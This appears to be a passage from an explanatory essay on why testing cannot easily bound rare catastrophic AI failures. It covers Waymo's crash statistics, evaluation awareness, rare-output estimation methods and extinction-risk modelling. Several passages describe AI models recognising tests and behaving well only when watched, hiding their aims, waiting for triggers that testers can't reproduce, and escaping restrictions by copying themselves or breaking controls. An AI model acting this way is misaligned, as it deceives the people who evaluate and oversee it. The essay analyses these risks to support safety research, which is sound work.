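The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few miles per version for a good comparison. Waymo therefore uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

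The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

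Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets gave little information about what the cars would do at a closed freeway. The incident shows that the 82% figure applies only to the kind of driving it was based on, not that the figure is wrong.

A rare kind of situation can account for most of a system's failures. Suppose a system has passed three million tests in familiar situations, which gives an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate. If one in 10,000 real situations is unfamiliar, and the system fails in half of those, its failure rate in use is at least one in 20,000. This is 50 times the bound, even though the tests were fair and their results were correct.

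### Why the count is harder for advanced AI

People use a general AI system for far more kinds of work than driving, and they keep finding new uses for it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers couldn't predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about AI and add that laboratory tests are unlikely to show with certainty how models will behave when they interact with users and each other.

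A large number of tests may also provide much less information than it seems to. Suppose a company runs three million test conversations based on only 300 scenarios. If failure depends mainly on the scenario, the company has effectively run about 300 tests, and the upper bound on the probability of failure is one in 100 instead of one in a million.

Unlike a flight computer, an AI may recognize that it is being tested, which can make the results misleading. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

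Those models are now more than a year old. Anthropic's simulated incidents showed that its newest models can also recognize tests, although recognizing a test doesn't always make them behave well.

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the tests it recognizes provide no evidence about its behavior in real use. If it recognizes 90% of three million tests, only the other 300,000 count, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognizes all of them, the tests provide no bound. Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but they also need to find out how often the model still recognizes them, and a model that conceals its aims might conceal this too.

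The test count also starts over with each new model. A company that runs 10,000 independent tests a day and replaces its model every two months can do about 600,000 tests on each one, which gives a bound of one in 200,000 at best. Results from earlier models are relevant, but how much depends on how similar the models are.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the chance that it will succeed in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the next one will be safe is about 92%. This assumes that the next model is no harder to make safe than the previous ones, which may be false if it is much more capable.

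Nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe by running a thousand worlds with a superintelligence and counting how many survive. Any record that people are alive to examine will also contain no extinctions, however high the risk was. Even ignoring this selection effect, ten years without a catastrophe would only put an upper bound of about 26% on the annual probability. That bound would apply to the AI of those ten years, but the worry is mostly about AI that nobody has built yet.

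### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Researchers have tried to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. A language model calculates probabilities for its next word and picks one at random according to them, and a developer can read those probabilities directly. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question with instructions for making a chemical weapon, the developer may be able to detect this without asking the question a million times.

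Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict what will happen after release. They estimate the probability of a harmful response to each question in a small sample. The highest estimates rise fairly regularly as the sample grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to a much larger number of questions. The table uses made-up numbers to show the kind of pattern their method assumes. In the table, each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the number of zeros in the odds falls by half.

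| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful response to the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in 100 million |
| 10,000 | One in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | One in 100 |
| 1 million | One in 10 |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions and looked only at the answers would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The probabilities would indicate that a harmful answer was likely once millions of people used the model.

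The method worked fairly well in experiments. When it used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is a big improvement on simple counting, but 90,000 is only a hundred times 900, and the gap between a feasible test and a one-in-a-billion limit can be much larger. The method also requires that the sample resemble the questions people will actually ask. The trend could be wrong if a model recognized the sample as a test, or if some entirely new type of question were more dangerous.

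Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events in very small models. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would produce a particular word or symbol when the true frequency was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. In that many runs, a one-in-a-million output has only about a 6% chance of appearing even once, so simple counting would usually give an estimate of zero. To check the methods' estimates, they ran the models about four billion times.

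One of the two approaches they compared is importance sampling, in which testers search for inputs that make the rare output more likely, test those inputs more often than they would naturally occur, and correct for this in the final estimate. For example, suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that may trigger a failure. A tester could put the phrase in every request and find that the model fails 40% of the time. If the model never fails without the phrase, its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.4 in a million, and a few hundred tests are enough to estimate it.

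Activation extrapolation instead uses the numbers the network calculates while processing ordinary inputs. If these numbers follow a regular pattern, researchers can estimate how often they will reach the extreme values that produce the rare output, much as engineers estimate the chance of a great flood from ordinary river levels. Both approaches worked better than simple counting, and importance sampling was the better of the two overall.

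Importance sampling may miss hidden hostility because the tester has to find inputs that trigger the failure, and an AI might wait for something that testers can't produce, such as convincing evidence of an event that hasn't happened yet. Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the trigger, so it could be valuable even though it did worse in these experiments. But nobody has shown that it works for an event as complicated as an attempt to seize power. Wu and Hilton could define their rare event exactly, as the appearance of one word or symbol, and then check their estimates by brute force, but testers can't do either for a catastrophe.

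### What a model of extinction would have to contain

If experiments can't measure the risk, we might be able to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a mathematical model would need in order to support a similar calculation for AI.

The paper illustrates its approach with a rocket that points straight at the Moon. Someone objects that it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be used to check this objection only if it includes the Moon's motion. A very crude model that does so might be enough, and accuracy in other respects can't make up for leaving the motion out.

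They apply the same test to Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, their name for the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. The table breaks a common argument for it into four steps and lists the requirements a model must meet to examine each one.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Example that falls short |
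|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | Human values that are not simple built-in labels | A game with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a flawed goal gains by taking things apart for resources | A world in which the AI can change or dismantle almost anything | An online conference venue whose parts are inert |
| Taken to the extreme, this kills everybody | An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
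| A powerful AI can get around any restrictions | At least one way around them, such as using people, copying itself or breaking the controls | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

The designers must also try to make the model reasonably accurate. For a rigorous answer, experts must be able to find strategies for the AI and prove that they are close to optimal. The real world is far too complicated for this, though it meets all the other conditions. Simple mathematical puzzles allow such proofs but meet few of the other conditions.

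Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all the conditions would be too complex to analyze. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the disaster the experiment was meant to investigate. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

This is a plausible worry, but they haven't proved that a simple enough model is impossible. They also suggest that researchers might split the problem and study each part with a manageable model. For instance, researchers can already test whether an AI will disable a restriction in a simulated office, even though the office contains nothing that represents extinction. The results would be evidence about the last step of the argument, but the other steps would need separate evidence.

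Proving the law would not establish how likely extinction is, either. The law is about AI that pursues a goal with unlimited power, and Kovarik and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build such an AI. A forecast would also require an estimate of how much power makes the danger appear.

### A high upper bound is not a high risk

If an AI passes 30 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%. If it passes 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. The bound fell because the AI passed more tests, not because it became safer. Similarly, Waymo's upper bound for serious crashes in Atlanta is higher than the human rate because its cars have driven fewer miles there, so the bound doesn't show that they drive worse than humans.

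Showing that a failure rate is high takes actual failures or other positive evidence of danger, but a few failures can be enough. Three failures in 100 tests, for example, show with 95% confidence that the rate is above about 0.8%. Tests can therefore reveal a dangerous system quickly, but they may never confirm that a system is as safe as people need.

When tests are too few to settle the question, people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI either has no fatal flaw or has one that appears in one situation in a million. An optimist puts the chance of a flaw at 10% and a pessimist puts it at 90%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, both estimates are almost unchanged, at 9.9% and 89.9%. After three million, the optimist's estimate falls to about 0.6% and the pessimist's to 31%. If nobody can run three million realistic tests, they have to argue about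 why they started at 10% and 90%.
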